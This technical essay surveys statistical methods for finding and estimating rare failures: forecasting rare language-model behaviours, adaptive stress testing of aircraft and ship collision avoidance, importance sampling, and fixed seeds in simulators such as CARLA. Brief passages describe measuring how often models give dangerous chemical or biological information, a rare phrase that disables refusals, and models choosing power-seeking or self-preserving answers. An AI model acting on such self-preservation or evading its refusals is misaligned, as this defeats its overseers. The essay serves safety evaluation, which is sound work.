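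Measuring a failure rate takes even more runs than putting a limit on it. For a failure rate p and n runs, the standard error divided by the rate is about 1/√(pn), so a relative error of 10% requires around 100 observed failures. If one run in a million fails, that takes about 100 million runs. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed by drawing dangerous noise more often and correcting the estimate afterwards.

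Another approach is to extrapolate from a small sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this for language models, which developers test on hundreds or thousands of queries before users send billions a day. A model may refuse a dangerous request when a tester tries it once, yet comply once in a thousand attempts. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even if every answer in the test was safe.

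The method has five steps:

1. The tester takes a sample of queries and measures the elicitation probability p of each.
2. The tester converts each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, the tester records the share S of queries that score at least as high.
4. The tester fits a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, the tester sets S to 1/n, reads the score from the line and converts it back to a probability.

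The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, these values approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow the Gumbel shape, whose upper tail gives a straight line in step 4. They support this assumption with an analogy to how language models improve with more training, and test it by experiment.

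Suppose the line gives a probability of 0.001 for the riskiest query in 100 and 0.01 for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Because the line is straight, −ln p falls by a third of its current value with each further factor of ten, so the forecast is about 0.05 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 0.13 for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

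| Forecast | Line through ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line was better in every case but far from exact. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter most for safety because they make a system look safer than it is.

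The third row of the table matters because many small risks can add up. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a language model can calculate directly. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. The method also forecast how often different instructions from developers would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. Those tests used artificial multiple-choice questions, and the researchers caution that a model may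 behave differently in open-ended use.

The forecasts depend on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the real ones. Attackers can break this assumption by changing their requests in response to the model's answers. The ten highest scores must also be far enough into the tail to lie on its straight part. If one query in a million contains an unusual phrase that switches off the model's refusals, a sample of 1,000 will probably include no such query. The largest query sets in the experiments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the samples, while a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover a millionfold increase.

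A tester could try the same method on a driving simulator by treating each scenario as a query and measuring how often it fails under new noise. With only one noise sequence per scenario, every measured failure rate would be 0 or 1, which would leave no tail to extrapolate. The tester would have to estimate small probabilities from repeated runs, since a simulator usually can't calculate them directly. Running each of 1,000 scenarios 1,000 times would take a million runs before the tester could make a forecast.

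Jones and colleagues also consider searching for the unwanted behaviour directly. They point out that a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice and may miss others if it looks in the wrong place or stops too early.

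## The case for searching over noise: adaptive stress testing and importance sampling

If one run in a million ends in a crash, a tester who draws the noise at random uses almost all the computing time on runs that end safely. Some testers instead choose the noise themselves to steer the simulation towards a crash, and record how probable that noise was. They need the probability because almost any system fails if its surroundings are hostile enough. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves across the road at the last moment. No driving system could avoid that collision, so testers learn little about the system from finding it, and much more from finding a failure under fairly ordinary noise.

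Corso and colleagues divide this kind of testing into three tasks. Let x be all the disturbances in a run and p(x) their probability.

- Falsification: find any x that makes the system break the safety rule.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among the x that cause a failure, find the one with the highest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: find the total probability of all the x that cause a failure.

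Adaptive stress testing performs the second task, and importance sampling the third.

### Finding the most likely failure

In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning agent chooses the noise. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest reward. The method works as follows:

1. The tester lists the disturbances and specifies their probability density p(x | s) in each state s.
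2. The simulator starts from a fixed state.
3. At each step the agent chooses a disturbance, the system under test reacts, and the simulator computes the next state.
4. The run ends when the system fails or time runs out.
5. The agent adjusts its choices to earn more reward, and the simulator starts again.

The aim is to find the disturbances x₀, …, x_{T−1} that maximise

p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1})

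subject to the final state s_T being a failure. Lee and colleagues turn this into a reward with three parts:

- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d, if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance;
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step.

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so raising one raises the other. The miss distance lets the agent learn before it has found any failure. If the score depended only on pass or fail, an aircraft that misses another by 600 feet would score the same as one that misses by six miles.

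Suppose a drone passes a mast 4 metres to its right, and two gusts push it sideways before it can correct its course. Each gust's push to the right, in metres, is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The drone hits the mast if the two pushes add up to at least 4 metres.

| Gusts (m) | Result | Sum of log-densities | Total reward, R_E = 0 | Total reward, R_E = 100 |
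|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Misses by 4 m | −1.84 | −5.84 | −5.84 |
| 1 and 1 | Misses by 2 m | −2.84 | −4.84 | −4.84 |
| 4 and 0 | Crash | −9.84 | −9.84 | 90.16 |
| 2 and 2 | Crash | −5.84 | −5.84 | 94.16 |

The most likely way to hit the mast is two gusts of 2 metres, whose joint density is 55 times that of a 4-metre gust followed by calm. But if R_E is 0, two gusts of 1 metre score highest, even though they miss the mast. If R_E is 100, every crash scores higher than every miss, and the log-densities only affect how the crashes rank against each other. Lee and colleagues note that the gap between R_E and −d must be large enough for crashes to outscore misses.

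The search does not measure how often the drone would crash. The two gusts add up to at least 4 metres in 0.23% of runs, and this figure depends on every combination of gusts that causes a crash, not only the most likely one.

### Searching a closed simulator through its seeds

The agent described so far needs to see the simulator's state and set the disturbances directly. Lee and colleagues could do neither, because the aircraft software they wanted to test was a compiled program that kept its internal state hidden. They solved the problem by having the agent choose seeds. The simulator only has to offer three functions:

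- Initialize returns it to the same starting state each time.
- Step takes a seed, sets the random number generator with it, draws a disturbance and moves the simulated world forward by one step. It returns the density of that disturbance, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred.
- IsTerminal reports whether the run is over.

The agent supplies a new seed at every step, so a run of 50 steps corresponds to a list of 50 seeds. The same list always produces the same run, so it can be used in place of the hidden state. To return to the situation after step 20, the program resets the simulator and replays the first 20 seeds.

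Lee and colleagues search these lists with Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs. Each node of the tree is a list of seeds, and each branch adds one more seed to the list. In every iteration, the program simulates one run from start to finish:

1. At a node it has visited N times before, the program tries a new random seed if it has so far tried fewer than kN^α seeds there.
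2. Otherwise it reuses the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Q is the average reward that runs have earned from that point on with this seed, and n is the number of times the program has tried it.
3. When it reaches a list that is not yet in the tree, it adds the list as a node and completes the run with random seeds.
4. It updates Q for every seed it chose within the tree, and saves the whole list if the run earned the highest total reward so far.

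Without the limit in step 1, the program would try a new seed on every visit and never learn which seeds lead to failures. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5, α to 0.85 and c to 100. After 100 visits to a node, the program has tried about 25 seeds there. In step 2, a seed it has tried once then gets a bonus of 215, compared with 43 for one it has tried 25 times, which makes the program more likely to retry seeds it has rarely tried.

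The result is a list of seeds that reproduces the failure exactly, so an engineer can step through the failure as they would one from a fixed-seed test.

### The aircraft experiment

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS, an older collision-avoidance system. Both systems monitor nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, tell the pilots to climb, descend or level off. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, a breach of the 500-foot and 100-foot separation rule described earlier.

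Each search started from one fixed encounter. The two-aircraft encounters came from a statistical model based on radar records of US airspace. In the three-aircraft encounters, the aircraft started on a circle and flew towards its centre. The agent influenced only the pilots' own flying. Pilots always obeyed the system's instructions, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after a later one.

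| Encounters | Searches | Simulated runs per search | Searches that found a near collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| Three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |

In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues gave tree search and plain random sampling the same computing time. Tree search found more near collisions as that time increased, while random sampling found none.

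The 18% is not a failure rate, because the encounters were of a kind likely to become dangerous and the agent looked for the worst noise in each. Lee and colleagues cite failure rates from separate simulations of almost six million encounters, where the probability of a near collision was 0.017% with ACAS X and 0.022% with TCAS. The 82 searches that found nothing don't show whether a near collision was impossible from that starting point or the search missed it. The 3/n bound does not apply to them because the runs were not independent random draws.

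Some of the failures revealed specific weaknesses. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded, so the aircraft that had been above began its climb from below the other. In a three-aircraft case, all three pilots received the same instruction and flew towards each other without gaining any vertical separation. This happened because the aircraft coordinated in pairs, and each received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this problem, so the search had found a real design flaw.

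Other failures required a pilot to fly hard against an instruction before obeying it, or to accelerate suddenly towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues think such sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots get an earlier traffic alert, which the simulator leaves out. The recorded probability of a failure is therefore only as accurate as the model of the disturbances.

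To find encounters in which one system failed and the other did not, they also ran two simulators on the same seeds, one with each system, and rewarded the agent for a near collision in only one. They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten highest-scoring runs from each.

| System that failed while the other did not | Runs with a near collision | Encounters these came from |
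|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | 28 of 27,000 | 10 of 2,700 |
| TCAS | 39 of 27,000 | 22 of 2,700 |

The number of encounters is the better comparison, since several of the ten runs from one encounter may be nearly identical. ACAS X does better in both columns, as it did in earlier studies with random sampling, but neither column measures how much it reduces the risk. The comparison uses common random numbers, so it has the weakness described earlier that the same seed may produce different noise once the two systems start to behave differently.

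### Choosing seeds or choosing values

Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated noise, so finding a bad seed doesn't help locate a worse one. Lee and colleagues therefore draw new seeds with equal probability, which makes each disturbance occur as often as the simulator's own model specifies.

As a result, the search still rarely draws extreme values. A standard normal draw exceeds 4 about once in 31,600 draws. With the settings for two aircraft, the program tries at most about 320 seeds for the first step of a run, so the chance that any of them gives a value above 4 is about 1%. In all 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps, it makes at most 100,000 draws. About three of these would exceed 4, and they might come at moments when they do no harm.

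Searching over seeds works better when a failure builds up from several moderately unlucky draws. In the drone example, about 7 of the 320 seeds would produce a first gust of at least 2 metres. The program can return to one of these seeds and look for a second strong gust, whereas plain random sampling would have to draw both in the same run.

A tester who can set the values directly can simply ask for a 4-metre gust. Similar values also tend to have similar effects, so a search can improve on a near miss in small steps. Corso and colleagues describe how simulated annealing does this. The program slightly changes the current disturbances, simulates the result and stops if the system fails. Otherwise it keeps the change with probability

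exp(−β(c′ − c))

or with certainty if this exceeds 1. Here c and c′ are the costs before and after the change, for example the miss distances in metres, and β determines how strict the program is. With β = 1, the program always keeps a change that brings the drone closer to the mast, and keeps one that adds 2 metres to the miss 14% of the time. Accepting some bad changes helps it escape from dead ends. The method would be useless with seeds, because changing a seed slightly changes the noise completely. Another algorithm in the survey, Las Vegas tree search, relies on the idea that extreme disturbances are more likely to make a system fail.

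A tester can set noise values directly only if the simulator accepts them from outside, and a simulator built from many separate modules may not. The search may also drift towards absurd values unless the tester penalises improbable ones. If the tester searches over seeds instead, the simulator generates every value from its own model, and the tester usually needs access only to a global seed. But finding the most likely failure still requires the simulator to report the probability density of each draw. If it reports only the miss distance and whether the system failed, the tester can search for failures but cannot rank them by probability.

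### Steering ships into a collision

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) set the values directly in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. They tested a ship with a simple collision-avoidance system that can respond to only one other ship at a time, by cutting the throttle to half and turning to starboard by a fixed angle. The agent controlled two other ships and tried to make one of them collide with the ship under test.

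The agent steered each ship by giving it up to five waypoints on the way to its destination, choosing a turn of up to 30 degrees and a distance for each. A ship could receive its next waypoint only when it came within 300 metres of the current one. Sitorus and colleagues restricted the agent in this way because agents that steer continuously tend to produce unrealistic chases. An earlier version of their method, which controlled only one ship, had produced near collisions but no actual ones.

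They compared three reinforcement-learning algorithms: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a recurrent version of PPO that remembers earlier observations, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns repeatedly from stored experience. Each trained for 10 million steps on 100 traffic situations. The table shows the share of those situations in which the trained agent caused a collision with the ship under test.

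| Algorithm | First training run | Mean of five training runs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | 68% | 66.8% | 64–69% |
| PPO | 58% | 65.2% | 58–71% |
| SAC | 54% | 51.8% | 43–57% |

After one training run, memory seemed to add 10 percentage points. Over five runs the difference shrank to 1.6 points, less than its standard error of about 2.4. SAC was clearly worse on average, but it caused a collision in one situation where the other two algorithms failed to, because the ship under test was much faster than the ships they controlled. One search algorithm may therefore find a failure in an encounter where another finds none.

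Sitorus and colleagues did not include random waypoints in the comparison, so the experiment does not show how much the training helped. They also measured collision rates on the same 100 situations they used for training.

They then changed the avoidance system so that it turned to port instead of starboard. The recurrent PPO agent had caused collisions in 68% of situations, but now caused them in only 19%. Much of this apparent improvement came from testing the new system with an agent trained against the old one. After another 10 million training steps, with each run using one of the two versions at random, the agent caused collisions in 55% of situations with either version. A developer who fixes a failure and then reruns an old search could likewise overestimate how much safer the new version is.

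The study also departs from the original aim of finding the most likely failure. Its reward accounts for probability only through a penalty for large changes in steering angle between consecutive waypoints, based on a bell curve centred on no change. Sitorus and colleagues do not report fitting this curve to real traffic. Another part of the reward encourages the ships to take an interception course, however unusual that would be at sea. The collisions therefore show that the avoidance system can fail during fairly smooth manoeuvres, but not how likely such encounters are.

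### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses deliberately chosen noise to estimate a failure rate. The tester draws the disturbances from a proposal distribution q, which makes failures common, instead of from their real-world distribution p. Each failure then counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x). After N runs the estimate is

P̂ = (1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · 1{xᵢ causes a failure}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. If a noise sequence is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal as in reality, a failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average because q cancels:

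∫ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · 1{x causes a failure} dx = ∫ p(x) · 1{x causes a failure} dx = P

where P is the true failure probability. This requires q(x) to be above zero wherever a failure has positive probability.

Suppose a system fails whenever a single standard normal noise value exceeds 4, which has a probability of 0.0000317. Estimating this probability with a relative error of 10% takes about 3.2 million runs with plain sampling. The tester could instead draw the noise from a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation. The weight is then

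p(x)/q(x) = exp(8 − 4x)

Half of the runs now fail, but each failure gets a very small weight, 0.00034 for a draw of 4 and 0.000006 for a draw of 5. The same precision takes only about 450 runs.

The saving depends on the choice of proposal.

| Mean of the proposal | Runs needed for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 3,160,000 |
| 2 | 5,270 |
| 4 | 450 |
| 6 | 3,180 |
| 8 | 1,100,000 |

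When the proposal has a mean of 8, almost every run fails, but the estimate of the failure probability is poor. About 89% of that probability lies just above the threshold, between 4 and 4.5. In 82% of campaigns with 1,000 runs, no draw falls in that range. The estimates from those campaigns average about a tenth of the true value, so the system looks much safer than it is.

Corso and colleagues give the formula for the ideal proposal:

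q*(x) = p(x) · 1{x causes a failure} / P

Under this proposal every run fails and every weight equals P, so a single run gives the exact answer. Testers cannot construct it directly because it depends on P, the probability they want to estimate. Importance sampling algorithms are designed to approximate it from failures already found, which is one way to combine the two methods in this section. In the example, the best proposal in the table is centred at 4, the most likely failing value.

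A proposal based on one known failure can miss others. Suppose the system also fails when the noise falls below −4, which doubles the failure rate. The proposal centred on 4 will almost never produce such a value, so the estimate will settle at half the true rate. Corso and colleagues recommend checking for unusually large weights as a sign of a bad proposal, but that would not help here, because the runs that would have large weights almost never occur. If the tester knew about both kinds of failure, drawing half the runs around 4 and half around −4 would give the right failure rate, again with about 450 runs.

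Long runs add another difficulty because the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose a drone meets 50 independent gusts, but only the five beside a wall can cause a crash. If the tester shifts the mean of every gust by half a standard deviation, the 45 harmless gusts still make the weights vary. The tester then needs roughly 77,000 times as many runs for an equally precise estimate as if they had shifted only the five gusts beside the wall. In December 2024, Delecki and colleagues described a method in which the proposal distribution depends on the simulator's current state, so it can leave the gusts unchanged in open air and strengthen them near the wall.

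### The assumption that disturbances contain all the randomness

Both methods assume that the tester's list of disturbances is complete. Corso and colleagues state this at the start of their survey, where they treat the system and its environment as fixed, "making disturbances the only way to affect the system". When Lee and colleagues replace noise values with seeds, they similarly assume that "all random processes in the simulator are derived from the pseudorandom number generator".

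The seed version needs this assumption because replaying a list of seeds must lead back to the same state. Corso and colleagues note that most path-planning methods, which build a failing run out of shorter segments, need it too. Reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results, handle randomness that the tester does not control better. But even if the search succeeds, the recorded probability leaves out the noise that the tester did not choose.

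In the aircraft experiment, the assumption held because Lee and colleagues removed most other sources of randomness. The sensors had no noise and the pilots' response times never varied. The searches therefore could not find failures caused by surveillance noise, which Lee and colleagues name as one reason near collisions can't be eliminated completely. They suggest adding random models of the sensors, the aircraft and the pilots' responses in future work.

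It is less clear whether the assumption holds for the ships. The simulator has separate modules for wind and surface current, which pass a speed and direction to the ship model. The agent neither sets nor observes these values, and Sitorus and colleagues do not say whether they vary at random or how they are seeded. If the wind and current were the same in every run, the collision rates apply only to those conditions. If they varied, the same waypoints could cause a collision in one run and a near miss in the next.

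## Does varying the scenario make up for repeating the noise?

If a team runs 1,000 different scenarios from the same seed, defenders of fixed seeds say the repetition does little harm, because the same noise can have different effects in different situations. A position error that changes nothing on an empty road may put the car in the wrong lane at a junction. Critics say that large and small errors occur at the same times in every run. If the sequence contains no large error in the first 20 seconds, and every scenario reaches its junction within that time, none of the 1,000 runs tests a large error at a junction. Whether varying the scenario makes up for repeating the noise depends on how the simulator assigns its random numbers and whether some noise sequences are much more dangerous than others.

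### When a new scenario changes the noise

If a simulator has only one random sequence, changing the scenario can accidentally change the noise. With seed 7, the toy generator from the first section draws 6, 1, 8, 11 and 10, and each gust is a draw divided by 16, minus one half. Suppose the tester adds a bird, which needs one random number per step to determine where it flies. The wind and the bird then take turns drawing from the sequence.

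| Scenario | Draws that the wind receives | First three gusts (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Drone alone | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | −0.125, −0.4375, 0 |
| Drone and bird, one shared sequence | 1st, 3rd, 5th | −0.125, 0, 0.125 |
| Drone and bird, separate wind stream | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | −0.125, −0.4375, 0 |

Changing the scenario changes the noise only if the new scenario uses a different number of random draws. If the tester moves a wall or raises the drone's starting height, every gust repeats. Adding a bird changes every gust after the first. Defenders of fixed seeds are therefore right, though partly by luck, that varying the scenario makes up for repeating the noise in many simple simulators.

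Klein and colleagues use separate streams to make comparisons fair, but these streams also make a fixed seed repeat its noise more exactly across scenarios. A team that keeps its old seed when it moves to a better-built simulator with separate streams may therefore get less varied noise than before.

### What shared noise costs

Let Xᵢ be 1 if run i fails and 0 if it passes, and let p be the probability of failure over random scenarios and random noise. Each Xᵢ has a variance of p(1 − p). Suppose all N runs share one noise sequence, and let r be the correlation that this creates between the outcomes of any two runs. The measured failure rate is the average of the Xᵢ, so its variance combines N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

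Var(X̄) = [N·p(1 − p) + N(N − 1)·r·p(1 − p)] / N² = p(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)r] / N

With n independent runs, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the earlier formula for the effective number of runs, here with a single seed:

n_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

| Correlation r | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | Limit, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91 | 500 | 909 | 1,000 |
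| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

With a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes, 1,000 scenarios provide about as much information as 20 independent runs, and adding another 9,000 provides very little more. If the true failure rate is 5%, the standard error of the estimate from 1,000 scenarios is 4.9 percentage points. A tester who assumed the runs were independent would calculate 0.69 percentage points.

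To see where such a correlation comes from, let p(w) be the share of all scenarios that fail under noise sequence w. If the tester draws the scenarios at random, then

r = Var[p(w)] / (p(1 − p))

So r is zero if every noise sequence causes failures in the same share of scenarios, even if which scenarios fail differs from one sequence to the next. The overall failure rate is 5% throughout the table.

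| Effect of the noise | r | Worth of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence defeats 5% of scenarios | 0 | 1,000 |
| Half the sequences defeat 10% of scenarios, the rest none | 0.053 | 19 |
| One sequence in 20 defeats every scenario | 1 | 1 |

The first row is the case that defenders of fixed seeds have in mind. Suppose each noise sequence contains one brief sensor dropout, and the time when the car must brake varies widely between scenarios. The dropout will coincide with the braking in about the same share of scenarios whenever it occurs. But if a pedestrian always steps out after eight seconds, only a dropout at eight seconds matters, and the results come closer to the last row, even if the weather or the colour of the cars varies.

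Rare failures are especially easy to miss when every scenario uses the same noise. Suppose one noise sequence in 100 is dangerous, and a dangerous sequence causes failures in 5% of scenarios, for an overall failure rate of 0.05%. A campaign of 1,000 scenarios, each with its own noise, has a 61% chance of missing the problem. If the scenarios all share one sequence, that chance rises to 99%, about the same as for a campaign of only 20 scenarios with independent noise.

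Shared noise can also help. If a gust to the left endangers the drone in half the scenarios and protects it in the other half, r may be slightly negative, and the runs then give more information than N independent ones would. A tester can't count on this without measuring r.

Using several noise sequences quickly reduces the loss. If r is 0.05 and the tester divides 1,000 scenarios evenly among 20 sequences, 50 runs share each sequence, and the campaign is equivalent to about 290 independent runs. With 200 sequences, it is equivalent to about 830. The next section describes a benchmark for AI agents that has the same problem, because its 24 test states share four noise sequences.

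### Estimating the correlation

A campaign with only one noise sequence can't reveal r, because it never shows what another sequence would have done. The tester has to run the same scenarios under several seeds:

1. Choose S scenarios and K seeds, and run every scenario with every seed. The simulator must hand out the noise as it does in the real campaign.
2. For each seed, calculate the share of scenarios that fail, and let V be the variance of these K shares.
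3. For each scenario, calculate the variance of its results across the seeds, and let v be the average of these S variances.
4. Calculate the average covariance between two scenarios, C = (S·V − v)/(S − 1).
5. Divide C by p(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. The result is the estimate of r.

Step 4 removes the variation that would appear between seeds even if the scenarios failed independently of one another. Both variances use the sample formula, which divides by K − 1.

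Suppose a team runs 50 scenarios under each of 20 seeds, and each scenario fails exactly once, giving 50 failures in 1,000 runs. The scenarios all have the same failure rate, but 18 of the seeds produce one failure each and the other two produce 16 each. Then V is 0.0085, v is 0.05 and C is 0.0077, so r is about 0.16. Running 1,000 scenarios on one seed would give about as much information as six independent runs. The measured failure rate would probably be near 2% or near 32%, depending on the seed.

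The estimate needs a reasonable number of seeds, because a handful may include no dangerous noise sequence, and r then looks close to zero.

### The default seeds in CARLA

In CARLA, an open-source simulator for driverless cars, a test campaign can repeat its sensor noise because of a default seed. CARLA's *Sensors reference* for version 0.9.14 describes a GNSS sensor, which reports the car's position as a satellite receiver would. Its noise seed and noise amplitude are both 0 by default, so a user who changes nothing gets perfect positions. The noise repeats only if the user turns it on without changing the seed. The inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation, has the same defaults.

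In CARLA's *GnssSensor.cpp*, each GNSS sensor has its own random number generator and draws three errors at every step, for latitude, longitude and altitude, whatever is happening in the scene. With the same seed and the same fixed time step, the car gets the same errors at the same moments in every scenario. Two receivers on one car also get identical errors if they have the same seed and noise settings. Software that cross-checks the two would then never be tested on a disagreement caused by noise.

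The lidar and the radar have random effects that are on by default.

| Sensor | Random effect by default | Default seed |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS | None | 0 |
| IMU | None | 0 |
| Lidar | Drops 45% of laser points | 0 |
| Radar | Chooses the direction of every ray | No seed among its settings |

The reference for CARLA 0.9.14 lists no seed for the lidar, so the value of 0 comes from *LidarDescription.h*. Whether the lidar's noise repeats across scenarios depends on its other settings. According to *RayCastLidar.cpp*, the sensor first makes random draws to decide which laser rays to skip, and the number of these draws doesn't depend on the scene. It then makes another draw for each detected point whose returning signal has an intensity of 0.8 or less. The intensity at d metres is exp(−0.004d), which falls to 0.8 at about 56 metres.

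The default range is 10 metres, so these further draws never happen and the lidar skips the same rays at the same moments in every scenario. If the user raises the range to 100 metres, a building 60 metres away causes extra draws and shifts all later dropouts. Adding noise to the measured distances has a similar effect, because each detected point then gets its own random error. So both sides of the dispute can be right about the same sensor, depending on its settings.

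The radar's rays also follow a repeating pattern. In CARLA's *Radar.cpp*, the number of rays depends on the time step, not the scene. At 20 steps per second, the default settings give 75 rays per step. CARLA's code never calls the functions for the radar that set seeds for the other sensors, so the radar's random number generator appears to start from the same built-in state each time.

Suppose a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide stands 50 metres ahead of the radar and 6 metres to one side. There is a 28% chance that no ray hits the pedestrian for half a second. If a tester changes only the weather, any such gap recurs at the same moment. Moving the pedestrian a metre further along changes which rays can hit them, so repeating the pattern does less harm.

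*CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced the latest version of CARLA in September 2025. The 2026 source code still gives the lidar a default seed of 0. For the GNSS and IMU, CARLA's set-up code also refers to a function that generates an unpredictable seed, so it is safer to compare the recorded errors from two runs before relying on the documented default. Algoryx's physics simulator, *AGX Dynamics 2.42.1.1*, also gives its lidar noise a fixed default seed, 783.

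Changing the seed from 0 to 1 may not change the noise at all. CARLA's generator multiplies the current number by 48,271 and keeps the remainder after division by 2³¹ − 1. Starting from 0, it would produce only zeros, so the C++ standard replaces a seed of 0 with 1. If CARLA passes the seed on unchanged, seeds 0 and 1 give identical sequences. Each number from seed 2 is then twice the matching number from seed 1, minus 2³¹ − 1 if the doubled number exceeds it, so uniform draws from the two seeds have a correlation of 0.5. Testers can avoid this by choosing seeds at random from a wide range instead of counting up from 0.

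### Full scenario coverage with one noise sequence

Testers often judge a campaign by how many of the listed scenario settings it has tried. *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (Proma and Alexander, 2023) gives the example of a car that must meet each of four types of road user at each of 15 junction shapes, which makes 60 test cases. Running all 60 gives 100% coverage, whether they all use the same seed or each has its own noise.

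Proma and Alexander also tested whether this kind of coverage helps to find faults. They simulated a camera-equipped car at a T-junction in CARLA, and chose combinations of weather and junction settings either at random or by favouring those they had used least. They planted three faults in the car's software. One made the car ignore another vehicle unless the detector was at least 80% confident, instead of the normal 70%. Random selection revealed more failures than the coverage method, although they had expected the opposite. They did not vary the noise separately, so the experiment can't show how much noise matters. But it is another reason not to treat high scenario coverage as evidence that a campaign has found most failures.

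Counting noise patterns in the same way is impractical. If a run has 50 gusts and the tester sorts each into weak, medium or strong, there are 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible patterns. The tester has to sample or search them instead, and a coverage score for the scenario settings doesn't reflect either.

Wehbe and Bak (2025), in *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)*, count the different behaviours that a system shows instead of the settings that the tester has tried. In their gearbox example, a behaviour is the order in which a sliding sleeve hits the upper and lower gear teeth before it slots into place. Their method assumes that similar inputs usually lead to the same behaviour:

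1. It simulates a random point in the space of inputs, such as a starting position and velocity.
2. It groups all the points that have produced the same behaviour, and draws the smallest convex region around each group, like a rubber band around pins.
3. It assumes that every point inside a region would produce the same behaviour, and skips it.
4. It simulates a new point outside all the regions. One version picks such a point at random, and the other looks for one as far from the regions as possible.

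The version that looks for distant points found rare behaviours much faster than random sampling did. These are averages over ten trials.

| System | Distant points | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Object crossing a grid (NAV 10) | Over 136 behaviours in 5,000 simulations | Fewer than half as many in 100,000 |
| Gearbox | 30 behaviours in 516 simulations | 30 behaviours in 4,358 |

In both examples the inputs are starting positions and velocities. The method requires the simulator to be a deterministic function of its inputs, and a tester with a noisy simulator can meet this requirement by fixing the seed. The search may then cover the starting conditions thoroughly but test only one noise sequence. It may also skip points where different noise would cause a failure. If the drone passes safely at heights of 4 and 8 metres, the method may skip 6 metres, although a different gust could cause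 a crash there.

Wehbe and Bak allow disturbances among the inputs, so a tester could make each gust an input. But with 50 gusts, a region has no volume until at least 51 runs have produced the same behaviour, and until then the method can skip almost nothing. Making the seed an input would not work either, because neighbouring seeds can produce completely different noise.

### Systems that adapt to repeated noise

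So far we have assumed that the system under test does not exploit the repeated noise. If developers train or tune a system on the same noise they test it with, it can learn to exploit the repetition, which makes its test results look better than its real performance.

Early research on Atari games had an extreme form of this problem. In the Arcade Learning Environment, where learning agents play Atari 2600 games, each game originally started from the same state, and in almost all games the same button presses always led to the same result. An agent could therefore succeed by memorising a sequence of presses. A program called the Brute, which ignored the screen and built its sequence by trial and error, could compete with agents that did look at the screen.

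Many researchers tried to prevent memorisation by having the agent wait a random number of frames, often up to 30, before it began to play. This varies the scenario but not the noise. Everything after the wait is still deterministic, and with only about 30 possible starting states, a program could memorise a separate sequence for each.

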